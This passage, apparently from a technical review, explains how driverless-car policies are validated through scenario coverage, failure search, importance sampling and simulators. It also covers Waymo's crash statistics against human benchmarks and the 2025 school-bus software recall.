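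The remedy is to count trips instead of situations. If 60 types each appeared on only one of the 100 trips, the next trip should bring about 0.6 new types on average. The trips still have to resemble those customers will take in the car. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenario types that are common in the mountains. Testers can estimate the missing mass separately for each region and season, but not for a region where they have no recordings.

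Traffic also changes. If a city introduces rental scooters, an estimate from the previous year will be too low. Developers can keep counting new types of situation after release, and a rising count would show that the old estimate no longer applies, but only after the cars had met the new situations.

### Failures inside a covered type

A policy can pass one test of a scenario type and fail another test of the same type. In Bulat and colleagues' parked-car scenario, BridgeDrive fails only when the gap is too narrow, so a single run with a wide gap would cover "driving between parked cars" without revealing the failure.

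Recorded scenarios can also stop testing the situation they were chosen for when the software changes. Hauer and colleagues describe a car that changes lane into a gap between two others on a motorway. One software version leaves too little space, so the test reveals a fault. The next version requires more space, so the car stays in its lane. Replaying the same recording then no longer tests a lane change, although the catalogue still lists that scenario type as covered. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that replaying recorded drives is generally equivalent to random testing, and that each new system needs new test cases.

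This is a strong objection to using coverage as a measure of safety, but coverage is still useful for finding omissions. If no test includes a cyclist at night, the coverage figure will show it. Even if many tests do, the tester still has to look for the speeds and distances at which the policy fails.

### Rare situations with severe consequences

The missing mass reflects only how often unseen situations occur, regardless of how dangerous they are. An unseen 0.4% made up of oddly parked cars would be much less worrying than one made up of people lying in the road.

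Pal and colleagues suggest multiplying each type's probability by a weight for its consequences. In their example with wearable sensors, a fall has a weight of 1 and walking 0.2. This works for types that testers know about but have rarely seen, but not for types that nobody has thought of, because nobody can assign them a weight.

The risk from unseen types of situation depends on the missing mass and on how often the policy fails in those types. With a missing mass of 0.4% and 100 situations an hour, a car meets an unseen type about every two and a half hours. If the policy fails in one out of 1,000 of these encounters, there is a failure about every 2,500 hours, compared with every 250,000 hours if it fails in one out of 100,000. Testers can roughly estimate the failure rate by testing the policy on a few known types withheld from its developers. Those types may be easier than unseen ones,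 however, because somebody was able to think of them.

### Coverage of what a planner has learned

For a learned policy, it also matters which situations the training data contained. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* describes a measure of the share of combinations of conditions in operation that never occurred in training. If a policy trained on dry days, wet days and dry nights also drives on wet nights, one of its four combinations of weather and light is new, so the value is 25%. The measure compares the training and operational data directly, so it doesn't require a list of all possible combinations.

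Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, tested whether a measure of this kind predicts a planner's mistakes. They turned nuPlan recordings into graphs and searched them for nine patterns, including a straight road, a roundabout and a vehicle ahead. For a scene s, coverage was

Coverage(s) = min(n, c(s)) / n,

where c(s) is the number of training scenes with the same set of patterns and n is the number that they considered sufficient. They multiplied this by one minus a score for the scene's complexity, because a planner probably needs more examples of complicated scenes. The result is a "competence" score.

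A planner trained on data from Singapore and tested on data from Boston made slightly smaller errors where its competence score was higher. But the correlations were only about −0.1, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in the errors. The share of predicted paths that ended more than 2 metres from the real one was actually higher at middle scores than at the lowest scores.

Braat and colleagues give two reasons for the weak result. First, a planner can do the right thing in an unfamiliar scene, for instance by staying still behind a stationary vehicle. Second, their nine patterns leave out parts of the scene that may affect the planner, such as which side of the road people drive on. A straight road in Boston counts as the same situation as one in Singapore, although traffic keeps to opposite sides. The experiment also cannot show how well coverage alone predicts errors, because the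 competence score combines coverage with complexity. A clearer test would compare only coverage with the planner's errors, using two cities where people drive on the same side.

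## Searching for failures and estimating rare crashes

Testers need to find the speeds and distances at which a policy fails and estimate how often these occur in traffic. Serious crashes are so rare that a fleet would take far too long to do both just by driving until it crashed.

### The 275-million-mile calculation

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. They used the US figure for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile carries a probability F of a fatal failure, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ, the same formula as for a run of passes on a test track. For 95% confidence, this chance has to fall to 5%:

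n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) = −2.996 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

That distance assumes that nobody dies. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving.

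A fleet of 3,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in five months, but putting that many cars on the road is close to releasing them. Strictly speaking, the mileage count also restarts each time the developers retrain the policy. Mileage is more useful for common events. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and about 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show, with the same confidence, that a fleet's crash rate is no higher.

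### Searching for a crash

Failure search treats testing as an optimisation problem. For a cut-in, the tester might score each run by the smallest distance between the two cars, and have a program vary the speeds and starting gap to minimise that distance. The program uses each result to choose the next values, so within a few hundred runs it may find a crash that random sampling would almost never produce.

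Other methods control the surrounding traffic moment by moment. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train the traffic, rewarding it for making the tested car fail and for doing so through the most probable behaviour possible. The second reward matters because almost any car will crash if the other drivers are determined to hit it.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that rewarded only crashes. A neural network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the tested car and could make each one change lane, brake or accelerate every tenth of a second. In one resulting crash, one vehicle cut in ahead of the tested car while two others closed in from behind, a combination that three drivers would hardly ever produce by chance.

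Search gives developers a list of failures to fix, which is valuable even if nobody knows how common they are, but it does not give a crash rate. If a search program makes a car crash in 50 of 1,000 runs, the 5% depends on the program as much as on the car, and a better program would raise it. If a search finds no failures, the program may simply be bad at finding them.

Testers also have to leave out crashes that no driver could avoid. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, built their cut-in test from 11,701 recorded cut-ins and excluded any case that required harder braking than human drivers had shown. They tested Autoware Universe, an open-source modular driving system, on 14 driving skills, with extra test cases where the risk was high, and it passed six. It had no collisions in 50 test cases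 with a person on a marked crossing, but it collided in 79% of cases with a person crossing elsewhere. This is an example of the child-beside-the-crossing problem. The 79% is not a crash rate for the road, because the testers chose the cases for their difficulty.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling also fills the test with dangerous events, but it then corrects for having made them so common. Let P(x) be the probability of a sequence of traffic x in ordinary traffic, and q(x) its probability in the test. After n runs, the estimated crash rate is

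(1/n) Σ W(x_i) · 1{crash in run i}, with W(x_i) = P(x_i) / q(x_i),

where the last factor in the sum is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The weight W is small when the test has made an event much more common than it is on the road.

Suppose that a dangerous cut-in happens on one trip in 100,000, and that the car crashes in 20% of them and never otherwise. The true crash rate is two per million trips. The tester makes 1,000 runs and puts a dangerous cut-in into half of them, which produces about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimate is

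100 × 0.00002 / 1,000 = 0.000002,

or two per million. To get an equally precise estimate from ordinary trips, the tester would need about 56 million of them.

The weight of a full simulation is the product of one factor for each moment. If a driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of running a red light in ordinary traffic and a 1 in 10 chance in the test, running the light multiplies the weight by 0.001.

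The example assumes that the car never crashes without a dangerous cut-in, but the test provides little evidence for this. Only 500 runs had ordinary traffic, and 500 passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%, which is 3,000 times the estimate. One crash in those runs would have had a weight of about 2 and raised the estimate a thousandfold. Importance sampling gives the right answer on average, but a single estimate can be far too low if the tester oversamples the wrong dangers.

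This is a serious problem for learned policies, because they can fail where a human would not. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), Liu and colleagues choose which vehicle should misbehave, and when, by estimating the chance that a human-like driver in the tested car's place would crash. So a policy that drives into walls with roads painted on them would get no extra tests near walls.

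### The speed-up reported in 2023

Feng and colleagues' main result was a way to learn which dangers to oversample. They trained a neural network to choose when a nearby vehicle should do something dangerous, and rewarded it for making the crash-rate estimate less variable. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this because almost every moment of driving is harmless and contains nothing useful to learn from. In their "dense" version, they removed the harmless moments, which made up 99.78% of the training data in the basic experiment.

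That experiment used drives of 400 metres on a simulated two-lane motorway. In ordinary simulated traffic, the car crashed about once in 6 million drives, so estimating the rate to within 30% took 190 million drives. In the dangerous traffic, it crashed about once in 300 drives, and after weighting, 91,000 drives gave the same precision, about 2,100 times fewer. With drives of 25 km, the method needed about 940 times fewer drives than ordinary simulation.

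The researchers also drove a real car, running an earlier version of Autoware, among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. Estimating the crash rate took 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million by the ordinary method. Their largest claimed speed-up, about 100,000 times, comes from this comparison, which counts only test drives and not the work of training the virtual traffic.

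Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the result of testing in the ordinary simulated traffic. An estimate can be unbiased in this sense even if the simulated traffic is unrealistic. Their simulation varied the roads and the moving vehicles, but not the weather or temporary changes such as roadworks.

### What the traffic model leaves out

Suppose the traffic model contains no ladders falling off vans. Then P(x) = 0 for every run with a ladder, so the run's weight is also 0. Even if the tester drops a ladder in front of the car in half the runs and the car crashes every time, those crashes add nothing to the estimated crash rate. This kind of estimate therefore leaves out the missing mass, however many runs the tester makes.

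Errors in the other probabilities directly affect the estimated crash rate. If dangerous cut-ins really happen three times as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate in the earlier example is six per million trips, not two. Another million runs would make the estimate of two more precise but would not correct it.

The probabilities of dangerous behaviour are also the hardest to estimate from recordings, because recordings contain very few crashes. Liu and colleagues add human error to their simulated traffic by giving each driver a small chance of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They then adjust the frequency of each kind of error until the mix of simulated crashes resembles the mix in real crashes.

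Their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, very close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. Most traffic models are not checked this well, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers had tuned the model to crash statistics. The comparison also covers only crashes between human drivers. People may behave differently around a car that brakes early and has no driver to make eye contact with, and the crash records cannot show how.

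### A crash every 332 miles

In this traffic, Liu and colleagues ran Autoware Universe for about 3,500 laps of a simulated town and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. They gave the software the exact positions of other road users, so the estimate doesn't account for anything its sensors might have missed. The experiment was published in 2026 but is older, since *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) had already reported a run of the same size.

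*TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator, reported 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles for the same system, about 2,000 times the human rate. Most of the difference between this ratio and the later work's 1,000 comes from the human rate, which was 1.86 crashes per million miles in *TeraSim* and 3.00 in the later work. With 3.00 in both, the ratios would be about 1,400 for *TeraSim* and 1,000 for the later work. Because claims that a car is so many times safer or more dangerous than a human depend on the human rate used, it helps to check that rate first.

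The same runs also revealed failures that nobody had been looking for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at the wrong moment, Autoware replanned its path and then got stuck. Its developers fixed this bug after Liu and colleagues reported it. Autoware also stopped on a green light at a junction because it predicted that a car facing a red light would keep going. In other runs, it repeatedly took its right of way when other drivers were clearly not going to stop, which caused several crashes.

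Liu and colleagues then ran Autoware in a real car on a test track, again with virtual traffic, and saw a similar variety of crashes. This helps to confirm that the simulated vehicle behaved like a real one, but it cannot show that the simulated traffic was realistic, because the traffic on the track came from the same kind of simulation.

### Do generated crashes look like real ones?

Many newer tools generate dangerous traffic with diffusion models (the kind of network behind many image generators) or with language models. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares crashes from two earlier tools with reconstructions of real crashes. LD-scene uses a language model to steer a diffusion model, while Strive searches a learned model of traffic motion for movements that end in a collision. Drivers in the real crashes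 braked harder and harder as the collision approached, but in the generated crashes the other vehicle mostly kept accelerating into the tested car. A policy that relies on other drivers to brake a little would therefore perform worse in these tests than on the road.

CrashSim starts with an ordinary recorded scene. A vision-language model picks a vehicle that could plausibly cause a crash, the software looks up a similar real crash, and a diffusion model generates traffic that follows the real crash's timing. In the generated scenarios, emergency responses such as hard braking took up 22% of the sequence leading to the crash, compared with 32% in real crashes and 12% when the tool had no real examples to follow.

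Peng and colleagues also compared the mix of crash types, using the total variation distance

½ Σ |p_k − r_k|,

where p_k and r_k are the shares of type k among generated and real crashes. CrashSim's distance was 0.093, so about 9% of its scenarios would have to change type to match the real mix. It produced too many lane-change crashes because the recorded scenes contained many cars side by side. The vision-language model had received the real crash statistics as a guide, so the close match is partly a result of giving it the answer.

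The normalised scores of five planners spanned a range of only 0.08 on the original recordings, but 0.58 on CrashSim's scenarios. This is a good reason to compare planners on generated crashes, although a test can also separate planners very well by being hard in ways that never matter on the road.

Most generators get less checking than this. Chandra Shekar and Arab, whose coverage figures came from generated encounters, used a language model to turn written descriptions of hazards into simulator code. They report that 91.5% of 200 generated scenarios matched their descriptions. This shows that the code followed the descriptions, but the hazards described may still be unlikely. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten earlier surveys of scenario generation, all of which named validation as a major challenge and noted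 the lack of standard quality measures.

How realistic a scenario has to be depends on its use. A scenario that reveals a fault in a policy only has to be possible, and the roundabout bug was worth fixing whether it appeared once a day or once a year. To estimate a crash rate, a tester also needs to know how often each scenario occurs, which generated crashes don't show. The tester can work this out from recorded traffic, but that is hardest for the rare scenarios that made a generator necessary.

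### Reconstructed scenes and learned world models

Testing an end-to-end policy in simulation requires images as well as traffic. One way to produce the images is to reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions and render it from the tested car's position. The rendering gets less reliable as the car moves away from the recording car's path, and the tester still has to decide how other road users react.

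A learned world model generates the images instead. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), the usual form is

p(o_{t+1} | o_{≤t}, a_{≤t}, c),

the probability of the next observation o given the observations and actions a so far, plus any conditions c that the tester sets, such as snow. The policy plans a path, the model generates what the cameras would record along it, and the policy plans again from the new images.

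Generating the images takes a lot of computing. *ZYT-World* (2026) reports four frames per second for seven cameras on two graphics processors. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), the planner replans every 16 generated frames, or about half a second of driving. *WorldOcc* (2026) simulates only which parts of the space around the car are occupied, without images or a learned world model. This is faster, but it works only for planners that take occupancy as input.

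World models can produce situations that recordings lack. The examples in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), from the Chinese electronics and car maker, include a horse in city traffic and rocks rolling onto a mountain road. But a hazard such as a pedestrian may also fade from the generated images before the car arrives, and the policy will then get credit for a safe run. In one test of how well Xiaomi's model kept track of an object, the overlap between the model's outline of the object and the correct one fell from 0.67 to 0.17 over 30 time steps. That test used a model from an earlier training stage, so the finished simulator may do better.

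### Comparing simulated with road results

The most direct way to check a simulator is to run several policies both in it and on the road. Xiaomi's developers did this with six versions of their own policy and found the strongest agreement published so far for a learned world model. For two kinds of error, dangerous lane changes and braking too late, the six versions ranked in the same order in the simulator as in tests with real vehicles. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because one score counted errors and the other counted successes.

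With only six versions, the correlation of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.98. The matching order is stronger evidence, since two orderings of six versions would match by chance only once in 720 times. But if each version improved on the last, almost any sensible test would rank them correctly. The developers also chose the two kinds of error as examples.

A simulator can rank versions of a driving policy perfectly and still get their crash rates wrong. If every version braked late ten times as often in the simulator as on the road, the ranking would still be correct. Developers could use that ranking to choose which version to develop further, but they would need much more evidence to decide whether the best one is safe.

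Other developers have published less. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a world model that reproduces failures from recorded drives and helps train policies. Road testers noticed improvements in the trained policy, but the paper gives no road-test figures.

The clearest disagreements involve less resource-intensive substitutes for closed-loop driving tests. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested policies in several simulated towns and found that their errors on recorded data predicted driving performance even more poorly than earlier studies had suggested. Giving more weight to moments when the model was uncertain raised the correlation by 13% in CARLA, and tests with a small physical vehicle platform supported the new measure. *Beyond the Benchmark* compared three versions of a planner on the same events. Scores from simulated runs of the plans mostly matched the world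 model's results on which version did better, while scores for the planned paths alone did not. Neither finding shows whether the world model's results match driving on real roads.

Liu and colleagues name sensor data and the behaviour of human road users as the two main sources of error in simulation. Comparing overall scores combines both errors. Testers could separate them by first replaying recorded traffic with simulated images, and then giving the policy exact object positions while simulated drivers react to it.

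### Correcting a simulator with road drives

Testers can also use a simulator without trusting it completely. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, measure the same situations on the road and in simulation, and use the differences to correct a much larger set of simulated results. If F is a road measurement, such as the smallest time to collision, and G is its simulated counterpart, the estimate of the road average is

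(1/n) Σ (F_i − βG_i) + (1/k) Σ βG′_j,

with n paired situations and k situations that only the simulator has run. The constant β sets how much the simulator counts. If simulated times to collision are always half a second too long, the error appears in both sums and cancels out.

With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · (1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)) · Var(F),

where ρ is the correlation between road and simulator across situations. With a correlation of 0.9 and a very large number of simulated runs, 1,000 road drives are worth about 5,300. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth only about 1,300. A bad simulator makes this method inefficient, whereas in importance sampling a bad traffic model makes the answer wrong. Xiaomi's 0.88 cannot go into the formula, because it compares versions of a policy and not situations.

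The extra simulated situations must come from the same mix of traffic as the road drives. The method is much better suited to common measurements than to crashes. If none of the 1,000 road drives includes a crash, the tester has no crashes to compare with the simulator's. Luo and colleagues explicitly leave rare extreme events to other methods.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed the published methods for reducing road testing, using automatic emergency braking as their example. They found gaps or other serious weaknesses in every method and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

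## Crash records and defect investigations of cars in service

Driverless cars have now driven enough miles on public roads for researchers to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. This comparison needs no simulator or traffic model, but it is possible only after release, and only one large fleet publishes the necessary data. Some faults go a long time without causing a crash, and people learn about those mainly from investigations of individual incidents.

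### Waymo's first 271 million driverless miles

Waymo regularly compares its crashes with those of human drivers. The latest figures cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo takes the crashes from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and counts them regardless of who was at fault.

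| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are based on a Poisson distribution, which applies if crashes happen independently and at a steady rate. For a count of 3, the 95% interval for the true average is 0.6 to 8.8. Since 8.8 is about 15% of the human figure of 58, the reduction in serious crashes could be as small as 85%. The intervals do not include the uncertainty in the human figures.

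The reduction in injury crashes varied by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected from human drivers. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against 169 expected, and these made up almost half of their injury crashes.

### How to match a human benchmark

A fair benchmark is the crash rate that human drivers would have had if they had done the same driving as the fleet. To match it for place, researchers calculate

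B = Σ w_j h_j,

where h_j is the human crash rate in area j and w_j is the share of the fleet's miles in that area.

Suppose that human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do 10% of their driving in the centre. The city average is then 2.4. If a robotaxi fleet does 80% of its driving in the centre, its matched benchmark, the rate for people driving the same mix of streets, is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2. A rate of 3 crashes per million miles would put the fleet 25% above the city average but 42% below the matched benchmark. Using the city average can also make a fleet look safer than human drivers when it isn't. A fleet that stays in the suburbs and has 2.2 crashes per million miles is 8% below the city average but 10% above the rate for people who drive there.

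Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from crash and mileage records for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and weights each small area according to how much Waymo's cars drive there. It does not adjust for time of day, because the mileage records for human drivers contain only annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the benchmark is too low if robotaxis drive a larger share of their miles at night than human drivers do, and too high if they drive a smaller share.

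Companies have to report even minor crashes of their automated cars, while about 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore divides the injury crash rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. It doesn't correct the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments because it has no estimate of how many go unreported.

The fleet's crash rate and the human crash rate also have to use the same unit. When two cars collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's own figures count its crashed vehicles, so comparing them with the 1.9 would make a fleet as safe as human drivers seem to crash about three quarters more often.

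### An independent comparison

*Rise of the machines*, by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, is the most recent independent comparison. It covers about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, but the researchers had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and crash reports.

The researchers began with 1,692 reports from all the companies that operate self-driving cars. Removing duplicates, incidents off public roads, manual driving and events that weren't crashes left 736 cases. The researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. This method avoids estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report, but it depends on the researchers' judgement and on descriptions that the companies wrote. They counted 22% of the cases as reportable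 or possibly reportable, and 64 of these involved a driverless Waymo.

Waymo's cars crashed 1.28 times per million miles, compared with 4.06 times for human drivers in the same areas and years, a ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

Some results for individual crash types are based on very few cases. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but they did so only twice, and the interval for the ratio of their rate to the human rate runs from 0.02 to 0.37. The cars had three crashes with cyclists, which gives a ratio of 1.19 and an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so their rate could be much lower or much higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's newer and larger data set has nine injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65.

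### Why the two San Francisco benchmarks differ

Teoh and colleagues put the rate of injury crashes among human drivers in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. In Phoenix their figures are much closer, at 1.33 and 1.95. Dividing 1.33 by 0.68 to correct for unreported crashes gives 1.96, which accounts for the whole difference. In San Francisco the same correction raises 1.27 only to 1.87.

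Much of the remaining difference is probably geographical. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, whereas Waymo's benchmark gives the most weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's method is the better match in principle, but it makes the San Francisco result depend heavily on the weighting. Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than either benchmark, by 76% in the IIHS study and 90% in Waymo's own figures.

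### Results by city

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's injury crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. Both Waymo's cars and human drivers have fewer injury crashes per mile in Phoenix than in Atlanta, so Waymo's smaller reduction relative to the benchmark in Phoenix does not mean that its cars drive worse there.

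Atlanta provides the best available evidence about a newly served city. Waymo (2025) left it out of the comparison because the cars had driven too few miles there, and Waymo (2026) added it this June. By the end of that month, Waymo's cars had been in about seven injury crashes in Atlanta, compared with 56 expected. Allowing for chance in Waymo's count, the reduction is between 74% and 95%, which is strong evidence that the cars' low crash rate carried over to Atlanta.

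The figure for serious injuries in Atlanta is much weaker evidence. Waymo reports a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have no such crashes about 15% of the time.

Small samples can also make a fleet look bad. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but Collision Repair Mag notes that this result comes from only two reportable crashes in about 555,000 miles. Austin's injury rate has since changed a lot, also because the count is small. In Waymo's figures, it fell from 0.70 per million miles through March 2026 to 0.52 three months later, because the fleet drove another 5 million miles there while the injury count stayed at about 11.

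The comparison does not yet include some cities where Waymo operates, such as Dallas, Houston and Miami. A difference between the training data and local traffic would matter most in these cities, but the comparison will not include them until the cars have driven there for some time.

### Empty cars and careless drivers

A driverless car often has nobody in it, so fewer people can get hurt in a crash. In the IIHS study, 48% of the Waymo cars in reportable crashes were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates this effect using crash reports from all operators. People got hurt in 66% of comparable crashes of human-driven cars and 28% of the driverless ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. When only driverless cars with passengers were counted, the injury share was 44% and the gap fell to 21.8 points. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap, although trips with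 passengers may also differ from empty ones in route and time of day.

Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good argument that empty seats do not explain most of the reduction. Having fewer people at risk is also a real benefit, unless robotaxis add a lot of traffic.

Another objection is that the average human driver sets a low standard. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, and Teoh and colleagues point out that a crash rate below this benchmark does not by itself make a fleet safe. A direct comparison with sober, attentive drivers is difficult because nobody has good mileage figures for them. Insurance data allow a comparison with people in newer cars, which tend to have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing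 of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo itself took part. Property damage claims were 86% lower and injury claims 90% lower than for the newest human-driven vehicles. The reductions compared with all drivers were only slightly larger, at 88% and 92%.

When Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers, it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. Police records treat human drivers the same way, so the comparison is consistent, but it does not count a crash in which a robotaxi brakes suddenly and makes two other cars collide.

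Jang's study compares the mix of crash types, so it does not need mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes' share of all crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 0.12 times as often as they were hit from behind. For human drivers, that ratio is 1. Without Waymo, the dominant operator, the driverless ratio was 0.14, though the interval ran from 0 to 0.45.

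Jang used a language model to classify the written reports and found that its classifications tended to follow the operator's version of events. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of them from the text. Jang therefore used the coded contact data for the rear-end result. IIHS's researchers read the same kind of report themselves and may have picked up some of the same bias.

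### What the crash rates cannot yet show

Fatal crashes are still too rare for a useful comparison. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 of them over 222 billion miles, or about one every 45 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about a third of the time. Over Waymo's total of 271 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes, and a fleet with half their rate about three. A fleet no safer than human drivers would still have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes no deaths and an unchanged system.

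Waymo's software has changed over time, but its crash data pool all versions, and newer ones count for more only because the fleet now drives more. In the three months to June 2026, its cars drove about 51 million miles. At that pace, a release used for four weeks would drive about 16 million miles and have about 10 injury crashes at the usual rate. If the release made injury crashes 50% more common, it would have about 16, but an unchanged fleet would have at least that many by chance about 7% of the time. A release could triple the rate of serious injuries and still probably have none in four weeks. Crash records are therefore a slow way to find out that an update has made driving more dangerous.

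The benchmark covers only surface streets, although Waymo's cars now use freeways too. None of the areas it covers gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) similarly caution that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

Crash rates are unknown for developers other than Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies have to report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. In the IIHS data, the former robotaxi company Cruise had 41 reportable driverless crashes, but nobody can calculate its crash rate without knowing how far its cars drove.

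Tesla publishes crash figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which uses an end-to-end policy. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), companies mostly compare recent figures of this kind with average human driving, without matching the vehicles or drivers. The figures also measure the policy together with the person supervising it. A low crash rate could come from a good policy, an alert driver or easy roads, so these figures are weak evidence of how the policy would drive alone.

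### The school-bus fault

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is extended, which signal that children are getting on or off. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The cars already had features that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and these had not caused the problem before. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car moved off while the stop arm was still out. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and the first known incident was on 22 September.

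That month the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers identified the fault the same month and installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email of 24 November, the NHTSA official Topka (2025) noted that the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents and had asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. Topka asked whether Waymo had done so. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo refused to suspend the service, because it believed the fix was sufficient, but agreed to a recall.

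Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the fault. The citations were dated between 25 September and 14 November.

District officials in Austin counted at least five more incidents after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Education Week (2026) put the district's total at 23 in January, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry. Atlanta's public schools recorded six incidents.

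*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describes a later incident in detail. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on the opposite side of the road. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

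In this case the car stopped correctly and used its fallback, but the human gave the wrong answer. This error differs from the fault in the recall filing, but one incident cannot explain the others. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined a probable cause.

### The November 2026 recall query

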